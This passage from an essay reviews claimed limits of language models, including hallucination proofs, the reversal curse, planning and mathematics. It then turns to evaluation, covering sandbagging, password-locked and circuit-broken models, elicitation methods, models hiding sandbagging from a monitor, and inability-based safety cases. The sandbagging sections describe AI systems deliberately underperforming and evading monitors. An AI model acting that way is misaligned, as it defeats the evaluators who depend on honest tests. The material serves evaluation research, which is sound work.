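| Steps written for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
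|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can, including the cup puzzle |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can |

(The first and last rows come from other work.)

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. A fixed network can't store an endless tape, but the text contains the tape's whole history. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to work out that position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

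Attention averages instead of adding, so position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps but as 3/20 after twenty, and the two values don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by pairing the first value with 1/10 and the second with 1/20. Both pairs have the ratio 3 to 1, so rescaling them to a standard length through normalization makes them identical, and attention can then match them.

The construction uses idealized attention and slightly altered normalization. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proves that T written steps are enough to compute anything a circuit with T gates can.

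The one-pass theorem still holds in 2026, but most people now use models that can write text before they answer. The theorem is of little use in determining what such a model can do.

### More power and less foresight

The written steps that lift the limit also make a model harder to predict. Transformers with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every problem in P. If a fixed-depth circuit could predict the final answer of any such transformer from its description and prompt, the circuit could also solve every problem in P, and TC⁰ would equal P. Most experts expect that the two classes differ, in which case no such circuit exists. If the chain's length is unlimited, Turing's halting proof applies, and no method can always tell whether the model will ever answer.

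A system weak enough for a theorem to place strong limits on what it can do is therefore also easier to forecast. The argument concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that every reasoning model is unpredictable.

### A limit that comes from training

Some limits remain even though suitable weights exist. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a text contains an even number of a's, is in TC⁰, so the one-pass theorem doesn't exclude it. But Jiang and colleagues list parity among the languages that transformers can't be trained to recognize. They also list the flip-flop language, where the task is to decide whether the last letter other than e is a b. The difficulty is learning from short examples a rule that also works on longer texts.

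Gwern observed in 2020 that GPT-3's answers to a parity problem stayed at 50:50 however many examples he added. The limit has held for models that answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes a running count can avoid it, and a model that can run programs can solve the problem with one line of code.

### A proof about the word "every"

In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) went further than Bender and Koller by arguing that language models cannot learn what "every" means, and therefore cannot grasp which sentences follow from which. They describe a situation as a list, such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is blue, a₃ is not blue". The model trains on short lists and must learn to identify the lists of any length, even infinite ones, in which every object is blue. They count this as success if the model gives all the right lists a probability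 above some fixed threshold and all the wrong ones a probability below it.

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so long lists are improbable. If each item has a probability of 0.9, a list of 44 blue objects has a probability of less than 1%. Whatever the threshold, a long enough list of blue objects will fall below it, and by the proof's standard the model has then failed. Another version of the proof assumes that the model initially gives every pattern the same probability, so that seeing many blue objects doesn't make "every object is blue" more probable than a rule with a later exception.

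But a model that answers "Is everything blue?" assigns a probability to the word "yes", and that probability needn't shrink as the list grows. Real models are also biased toward some patterns over others, as Wang and Ma found when they trained models on reversed English. The theorem follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions don't describe how a chatbot answers a question.

In the paper's tests, BERT-large answered correctly for all five pairs of objects with matching colours and wrongly for all five with different colours. RoBERTa-large, a similar model, recognized only 4 of 53 lists that contained an exception, and none with five or more objects. A model that nearly always answered yes would get about the same results. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT did better, but their results varied from day to day. Asher and colleagues held that their results applied to arbitrarily large models, and that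 full mastery of language would need a different approach.

Mathematics provides a demanding test of this conclusion. In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, has no zeros in a certain infinite region. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the result has a formal version in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof and would reject one that misused "every". A finite argument can establish a fact about infinitely many objects without going through them one by one, and the 2023 paper's definition of learning does not allow for this. A current model might still miss the one red item in a very long list.

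### A proof that hallucination is inevitable

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) number all language models of a certain kind and all possible questions. They then define the "correct" answer to question 0 as one that model 0 doesn't give, the correct answer to question 1 as one that model 1 doesn't give, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all lower-numbered models, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

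This proof is valid, but it defines "truth" to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues argue that because their formal world is part of the real one, nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. This doesn't follow, because whether a shark is a fish doesn't depend on what any model answers, and the proof doesn't show that the actual facts are among the sets of answers that a model must get wrong. The undecidability of some questions does imply the weaker conclusion that no program can answer every question correctly, but a program can still say that it doesn't know.

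The paper's general theorem doesn't apply to models that get information from outside sources, such as databases. The paper also makes an exception for models that never answer, since they don't hallucinate. Many readers overlooked these important exceptions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says the theorem has "profound practical implications". In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) report that an online encyclopedia and a journalist had also presented results of this kind as fundamental limits.

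Suzuki and colleagues reply that an infinite set of questions can still have a tiny probability. Suppose that half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words, an eighth are three words, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question longer than 20 words is wrong about infinitely many questions, but only about one in a million questions asked is that long. They prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, but they don't show that any realistic amount would be enough.

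Other research explains hallucination statistically. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under some conditions, models that predict text well should hallucinate at a certain rate, but cautioned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, add that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

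OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which presents this research to the public, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception, because models can decline to answer when uncertain. Illinois Tech's library guide for students, *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, cites the paper but says that hallucinations are now known to be inevitable.

Models do still hallucinate, so a warning to check their answers remains good advice. The diagonal proof just isn't the reason for it.

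### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on sentences like "A is B" don't learn that B is A. They tested GPT-4 on a large set of celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. GPT-4 could name the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but could name the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. This gap might come from how often each fact appears online, so the researchers also trained models on invented people. When asked in the reverse direction, these models gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

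This failure probably comes from training models to predict the next word. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more likely after his, but does not directly make his more likely after hers. Models can usually reverse the statement when it is in the prompt.

A 2026 model that can name Pfeiffer's son doesn't refute the claim, because many web pages now state this famous example in the reverse order and a model with a search engine can look it up. A fair test would need new invented facts, training in one direction only, and no tools. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) found that models did far better on reversed questions after training on text in both directions, which supports the explanation. The narrow claim about ordinary next-word training therefore still looks sound. It has lasted partly because it specifies the kind of training, the direction and the lack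 of help. Some readers took it to mean that models can't make a simple logical inference, but that was already wrong in 2023.

### Planning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) stated another limit in the title of their paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. Their evidence came largely from puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 had solved about a third of these, but almost none when the researchers replaced words like "stack" with unrelated ones. The new words left the logic unchanged, so the drop suggested that the model was relying on familiar wording. The claim was about models planning without help, and the researchers recommended pairing them with separate programs that check each plan.

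Later in 2024, some of the same researchers tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of a set of puzzles that needed at least 20 steps. They described it as a different kind of system, a "large reasoning model". With that distinction, the original claim could still hold for models that answer at once. It is plausible for long plans, because those models compute in a fixed number of sequential steps. But o1-preview also generates text one token at a time, so the claim was false of autoregressive models in general.

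By late 2026, according to time-horizon estimates, the best agents could finish software tasks that take a person about a week. Such work requires choosing an order of steps and revising it, so the general claim that models cannot plan has failed. The progress came from later models and longer chains of thought, and tools helped by letting agents test part of a plan before continuing. Claude also prepared the rhyme "rabbit" before starting a line of a poem, which is small-scale evidence against the claim if it refers to internal processes.

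Success on software tasks is weak evidence about whether the agents find the best plan or can tell when no plan exists.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. These included the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about taking pairs of people across a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be together. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that, according to the study, even the most advanced reasoning models don't really think. It also reported that o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to develop general problem-solving abilities, and that their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain complexity.

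Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test's design caused some of the zero scores. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the scoring still counted the models as failing it. For the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write out every move. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, while the models' limit was about 64,000. Some replies included a statement that the model was stopping to save space. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models succeeded with 15 disks.

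These flaws don't explain all the failures. The models were already doing badly at around eight disks, which take only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Later work on the Tower of Hanoi suggests that much of the decline has a more ordinary cause, the accumulation of small random errors. *A model of errors in transformers* found that accuracy fell in the pattern such errors would produce, and the million-step system solved the puzzle with 20 disks by splitting it up and voting. A person who knows the method perfectly would probably also slip somewhere in 1,000 moves written from memory.

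The study found that three models from early 2025 were weak at long, exact work without tools, but a flawed test exaggerated the weakness. The wider conclusion about general problem-solving has fared badly, because models from 2026 have solved open problems in most broad areas of mathematics.

### New mathematics

The claim that models cannot produce new mathematics is a special case of the popular claim, discussed by Masley, that AI cannot create new knowledge. It was easy to believe for a long time. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI systems still struggled with high-school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems designed for top experts. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI systems a week to solve ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in their training data. The systems solved more than half of them, according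 to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. The disproof was enough to refute the claim in its plain form.

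On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Most took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with internal Claude models.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The count also answers a narrower version of the claim, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's October release they made up 21%.

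Another fallback claim is that the models only recombine existing ideas, and there is some evidence for it. Leech and colleagues note that the 199-page paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. But Sauer called these solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), and remarked that mathematicians too are said to reuse just a few tricks. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that people who understood the papers' "clever new ideas" could do all sorts of new things with them.

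Masley's narrower question, whether a model could invent a radically new concept, remains open and is hard to test because almost any new concept has some precedent. The broad claim failed because later models were better. It was based only on the failures of earlier models, whereas the claim about one-pass transformers was based on a theorem.

### Which claims people remember

This record could mislead a forecaster into thinking that every stated limit will soon be overcome. The claims in it became famous because they were bold, and bold claims are more likely to be wrong than modest ones. Refutations also usually get more attention than limits that continue to hold. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims hold and 100 fail, and people hear about half of the failures but only 2% of the claims that hold. They will hear of 50 claims that failed and 18 that held, so nearly three quarters of the claims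 they know about will have failed, although the true share is one in ten.

Researchers also tend to test tasks that models can almost do, because they learn little from a hopeless test. The limits they report are therefore the ones that a slightly better model is most likely to pass. Duller limits attract no attention. For example, no model can write out all the strings of 40 zeros and ones, because there are about a trillion of them. Xu and colleagues include this kind of task in their list of hard problems, and they are plainly right that a model without tools can't do it, although a computer program could.

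Selection affects reports of success too. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve. For the October release, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to 9% of them, and the full solutions to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. A forecaster who knew only the successes might greatly overestimate the model's chance of solving the next open problem.

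A refutation also shows less than people tend to assume. If one model can do a task, the task isn't beyond all models, but cheaper models may still be unable to do it, the same model may not do it reliably, and related tasks may still be out of reach. The roughly 3,600 problems that the model left unsolved are a better guide to its present limits than the old claims it refuted. But each problem got only a few hours of computing, and a longer attempt might solve some of them.

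## When failing a test shows that a model lacks an ability

OpenAI's model failed to solve 3,600 open problems, but it may still be able to solve some of them. Before concluding that it lacks the ability, a tester has to rule out the other reasons why a capable model might fail.

### Why capable models fail

Most of these problems have already led people to conclude wrongly that a model lacked an ability. GPT-3 was given poor prompts, models had too few attempts or too little room to list the moves of the Tower of Hanoi, and a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. A careful tester can fix all of these problems by improving the prompt, supplying tools, allowing more attempts and checking the test.

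Suppressed abilities are a harder problem. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging that developers induce, usually for research, from sandbagging that arises from a model's own learned objectives. It cites controlled experiments in which models underperformed without being told to. Putting more effort into a test may not reveal such a model's abilities, because the model can fail the improved test too.

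### Once or every time

"Can" may mean that a model sometimes succeeds or that it nearly always does. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If every question has the same independent 3% chance of error on each try, the model will answer only about 86% of them correctly five times in a row. It will get the other 14% sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and neither "can" nor "cannot" describes its ability on those questions well.

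Whether "cannot" should mean "never succeeds" or "doesn't succeed reliably" depends on the harm. Someone who wants a recipe for a poison can ask a hundred times and needs only one good answer, provided they can recognize it. A company that wants to replace its researchers needs a model that rarely fails. When METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it judged the model "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. One successful project wouldn't refute that judgment. A claim that a model is unreliable is much easier to support than a claim that it will never succeed, but it doesn't rule out harms that need only one success.

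### Hiding an ability to see who can find it

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would probably have passed. Nobody knows which hidden abilities an ordinary model has, so researchers deliberately hide a known ability in a model and see which methods reveal it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning a locked model (training it further) on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow subject. A few examples could hardly have taught the ability from scratch, so they must mostly have undone the lock. Rewarding good answers, which requires a way to judge them but no demonstrations, also often worked,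 though less reliably. This may be the only method available for a task that no person can do.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) added a tougher lock called circuit-breaking, which trains a model to reroute its internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the ordinary password-locked model and the circuit-broken one. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

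### Finding the switch

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, think that steering failed because researchers did it the wrong way. Let h be the list of numbers at one layer of a locked model, and let v be the direction in which h moves, on average, when someone adds the password. The product hᵀv is the position of h along that direction. Reference-grafting replaces h with

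h − (hᵀv)v + t\*v,

which removes the current position and inserts t\*, the average position when the password is present. The weights don't change.

In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was 68. When Le and colleagues moved the position from −28 towards 68, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, near 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the position to zero, a common intervention, therefore leaves this model mostly locked, although it works in models whose unlocked position is near zero.

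They tried several methods on eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion weights, using multiple-choice science questions. They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between accuracy without the password and accuracy with it:

| Method | Share of the gap closed, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | 94% to 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
| Setting the position to zero | 6% to 101% |
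| Adding random noise to the weights | 0% to 3% |

Grafting needed only two to five pairs of examples, one with the password and one without in each pair. A direction found on school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge about dangerous biology, so an auditor might be able to look for a password lock using harmless material.

Grafting needs a sample of the model behaving honestly, but an auditor who suspects a real model of sandbagging has no password to produce one. Without using the password at all, Le and colleagues closed only about 28% of the gap on dangerous knowledge. An auditor also can't use the direction from a different kind of sandbagging, because the directions for instructed and trained sandbagging were almost unrelated. Applying the instructed direction to a trained lock recovered about 0% of the gap.

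In an experiment closer to the case that worries people, they rewarded a model for answering wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. Its accuracy on such prompts, including ones worded in new ways, fell from 85% to 4%. Grafting closed 99% of that gap. But they also tried a version where the model wrote free text instead of choosing a letter, and in three of four training runs, no graft worked while keeping the text fluent.

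### Where the methods disagree

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for suppression in attention heads, the parts of a layer that each mix information from different positions in their own way. They recorded every head's output on 400 questions, once with an honest prompt and once with a prompt that encouraged wrong answers, and linked the pairs of heads whose outputs varied together most strongly. When the models sandbagged, heads had fewer links within their own group in all 16 comparisons, across four models and four ways of grouping the heads. Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered some of the suppressed accuracy and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. Training a small adjustment to those heads on a few correct answers recovered more of the suppressed accuracy.

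How well a method worked depended heavily on the model. When instructed to underperform, Qwen3-32B scored about 27% on a general knowledge test, and adding five worked examples to the prompt raised this to 73%. Adding five examples lowered Mistral-24B's score from about 24% to 16%. Mistral's score rose to 68% with full fine-tuning and to 71% with the trained adjustment.

The researchers also tested locked Mistral models built for *The Elicitation Game*. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

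| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Trained adjustment to selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

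No method was best on all four. On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well as the new method or better, and a tester who used only fine-tuning would have missed most of the ability.

This conflicts with the results of Le and colleagues, whose fine-tuning closed at least 90% of the gap on every password-locked model. Their fine-tuning closed no more than 19% of the gap on a circuit-broken model that they built, whereas fine-tuning worked well on the circuit-broken base model in the table. The two groups used different training data and settings, and fine-tuning seems to be sensitive to both. Results with noise also conflict. Tice and colleagues earlier found that noise raised the scores of sandbagging models, including two with password locks, but it did almost nothing for the eleven models that Le and colleagues locked.

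The scoring method can also make an ability seem recovered when it isn't. When Le and colleagues scored only the letter the model chose, grafting seemed to close 89% of the gap on a released circuit-broken model. When they let the model write, much of the text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35%. Grafting slightly lowered accuracy on the circuit-broken model they built themselves.

The failure of a single method, even one with a good record, is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The failure of several methods that work in different ways is stronger evidence, because one method may reveal a hidden ability that another misses.

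Password-locked models may also reveal their abilities more readily than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). That project used ten altered copies of one model and a single team of auditors, too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed. Tice and colleagues tested something closer to a natural case. They told Mistral Large to do its best, but it found a note from a developer that gave it a reason to underperform. In two runs with noise, its accuracy on 30 school mathematics problems rose from about 67% to 100%. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one small set of problems.

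### What no behavioural test can show

Even a perfect set of prompts has a limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an agent by its partition, the way it sorts inputs into groups whose members it can't tell apart. The agent must respond the same way to every input in a group.

Suppose a weak model can't distinguish two X-ray images, one of a harmless growth and one of a cancer. It has to give both the same diagnosis, so a tester who shows it both will see it get at least one wrong. A strong model that can tell them apart could still ignore the difference and give the same answers as the weak one. Passing such a test can therefore prove that a model can tell two inputs apart, but a model that fails may also have that ability.

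The formal result compares a model B with a weaker model C, where B can distinguish every pair of inputs that C can. Write β(s) for a model's reply to input s. Then B can in principle reply so that

β_B(s) = β_C(s) for every input s,

and no tester who sees only replies can tell B from C, however clever the questions. The equation makes this almost obvious, since identical replies leave identical evidence.

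The proof makes several assumptions. The reply must depend only on the current input, including any random seed, so the model carries no memory from one question to the next. The imitation must be exact on every input the tester might try, and B must be able to work out what C would say. Mahran says explicitly that the theorem shows a suitable set of replies exists, not that any real model could compute it.

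The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning or noise, because they change the model. A prompt that unlocks a hidden ability doesn't contradict the theorem, because it shows that the imitation wasn't exact. Tools that read a model's internal activity can help to the extent that the model can't control what they read. But a tool that gives the same reading for two different internal states can't prove that a distinction is absent.

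The theory also explains why treating poor performance as a sign of concealment is risky. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the tester sends an input and accepts any reply they can't distinguish from it. A concealing model that knows what the tester can distinguish passes every time, while an honest model with less precise perception fails. A detector that flagged failures would therefore flag only the honest model. The test has little practical value for language models, because a model can pass by copying its prompt without understanding it.

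Li and Siegel (2025) asked models to sandbag while a second model monitored their reasoning and answers. The monitor approved 2–6% of successful attempts when the sandbagging models didn't know about it, and 16–36% when they knew and tried to hide the sandbagging. For most models, trying to hide it also made the sandbagging less successful. These models were poor at imitating a lack of ability, so tests of behaviour still worked on most attempts. Better models may imitate it better, and their replies wouldn't necessarily show that they were doing so.

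### Safety cases that depend on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One kind argues that the model lacks an ability it would need to cause the harm. Developers like this argument because it does not depend on the model's motives or the strength of the safeguards.

To argue that a model can't cause a particular harm, a developer picks a step the harm requires, such as carrying out a long project unaided, and shows that the model fails at it despite strong elicitation. The developer also needs to leave a margin for better prompts and tools that other people may find later. As models improve, they pass these tests, which then no longer support the argument, and the developer needs harder tests that the models still fail.

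In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

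METR (2026) criticised the survey's size and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence because many people had access to the model and good reasons to try. It would be much weaker evidence about an ability that people would keep secret if they discovered it.

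METR's own tests later stopped giving an upper limit on a model's abilities. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It judged that the model probably could not automate long projects, drawing on past trends and information from Anthropic. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

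Anthropic published its next risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that its best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

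Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Still, their reasoning implies that if limited ability is the main reason to think the risk is low, that reason weakens with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay just as good.

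A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reviewers had much more access to internal data this time.

### "Unlikely" instead of "cannot"

Developers and evaluators now mostly avoid the word "cannot". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and lists as a limitation the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes. METR (2026) wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. It dated this judgement to 23 September and said that it had used the model through an interface and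 received some information from Anthropic.

The supporting evidence has become broader too. For the earlier Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, all supplied by Anthropic. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model, including its reasoning. One covered open-ended research, and another was a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly.

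"Unlikely" is more honest than "cannot", but it could mean 5% or 40%. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own view without trusting the evaluators' judgement.

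### How far a failed search should move an estimate

Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume the model's cooperation. That is right if the case is meant to be a proof. But just because a model could exactly imitate one that lacks the ability doesn't mean it is likely to, and failure despite strong, documented efforts to elicit the ability is still evidence that the model lacks it. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong that evidence is.

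Imagine 100 models about which a tester knows equally little, and suppose that 50 of them have the ability. If testing reveals the ability in 80% of the models that have it, it exposes 40 of the 50. The other ten fail the test, as do the 50 models that lack the ability. Of the 60 models that fail, ten have it:

P(ability | failure) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

The failed search cuts the probability from 50% to 17%, but the result depends on the starting probability. If the previous model had nearly managed the task, the tester might start at 90%, and the same failure would lower that to 64%.

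The conclusion depends just as much on the 80% chance that the search would find the ability if the model had it. An evaluator could estimate that chance by hiding abilities in copies of the model and having testers look for them. If the testers found eight out of ten, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 44% to 97%. Starting from a 50% chance that the model has the ability, a failed search would then leave a chance of between about 2% and 36%. Hiding an ability costs little compared with training a frontier model, so evaluators have little reason to stop at ten.

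A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If it independently exposes the ability in 80% of the ten remaining models that have it, two such models are left among the 52 that still fail, or about 4%. But the first search may have found every ability except those the models were concealing. Repeating it would then leave the figure at 17%, however many hours the testers spent. They would do better to switch from prompting to fine-tuning, or to examine the models' internal activity.

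A manager deciding whether to keep a programmer on a project can accept a 17% chance of being wrong about the programmer's ability, but that chance is far too high when a failed test is the only protection against a catastrophe. A developer facing that risk needs safeguards that would work even if the model had the ability, and evidence for them that doesn't depend on the same tests.

### Wording a claim that someone can check

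A bounded inability claim fills in the six parts discussed earlier, from the model to the period, and adds how hard the testers tried and how often their methods find abilities known to be present. A sample in which the behaviour never occurs can bound how often it happens under the tested conditions, but it needs this extra information to say much about what a determined user could achieve. The claim should also state what would overturn it. With invented figures, it might read:

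> In November 2026, our testers tried to get model M to complete 12 three-week research projects to the standard of a published paper. M had web access, a code interpreter and ten attempts at each project, but completed none to that standard. The testers spent 600 hours on prompting and fine-tuning, using methods that had recovered 16 of 20 abilities hidden in copies of M. We therefore now put the chance that a user with similar resources could get M to complete such a project at about 17%, down from 50%. We will withdraw this estimate if M completes one, if its weights or tools change, or on 1 June 2027, whichever comes first.
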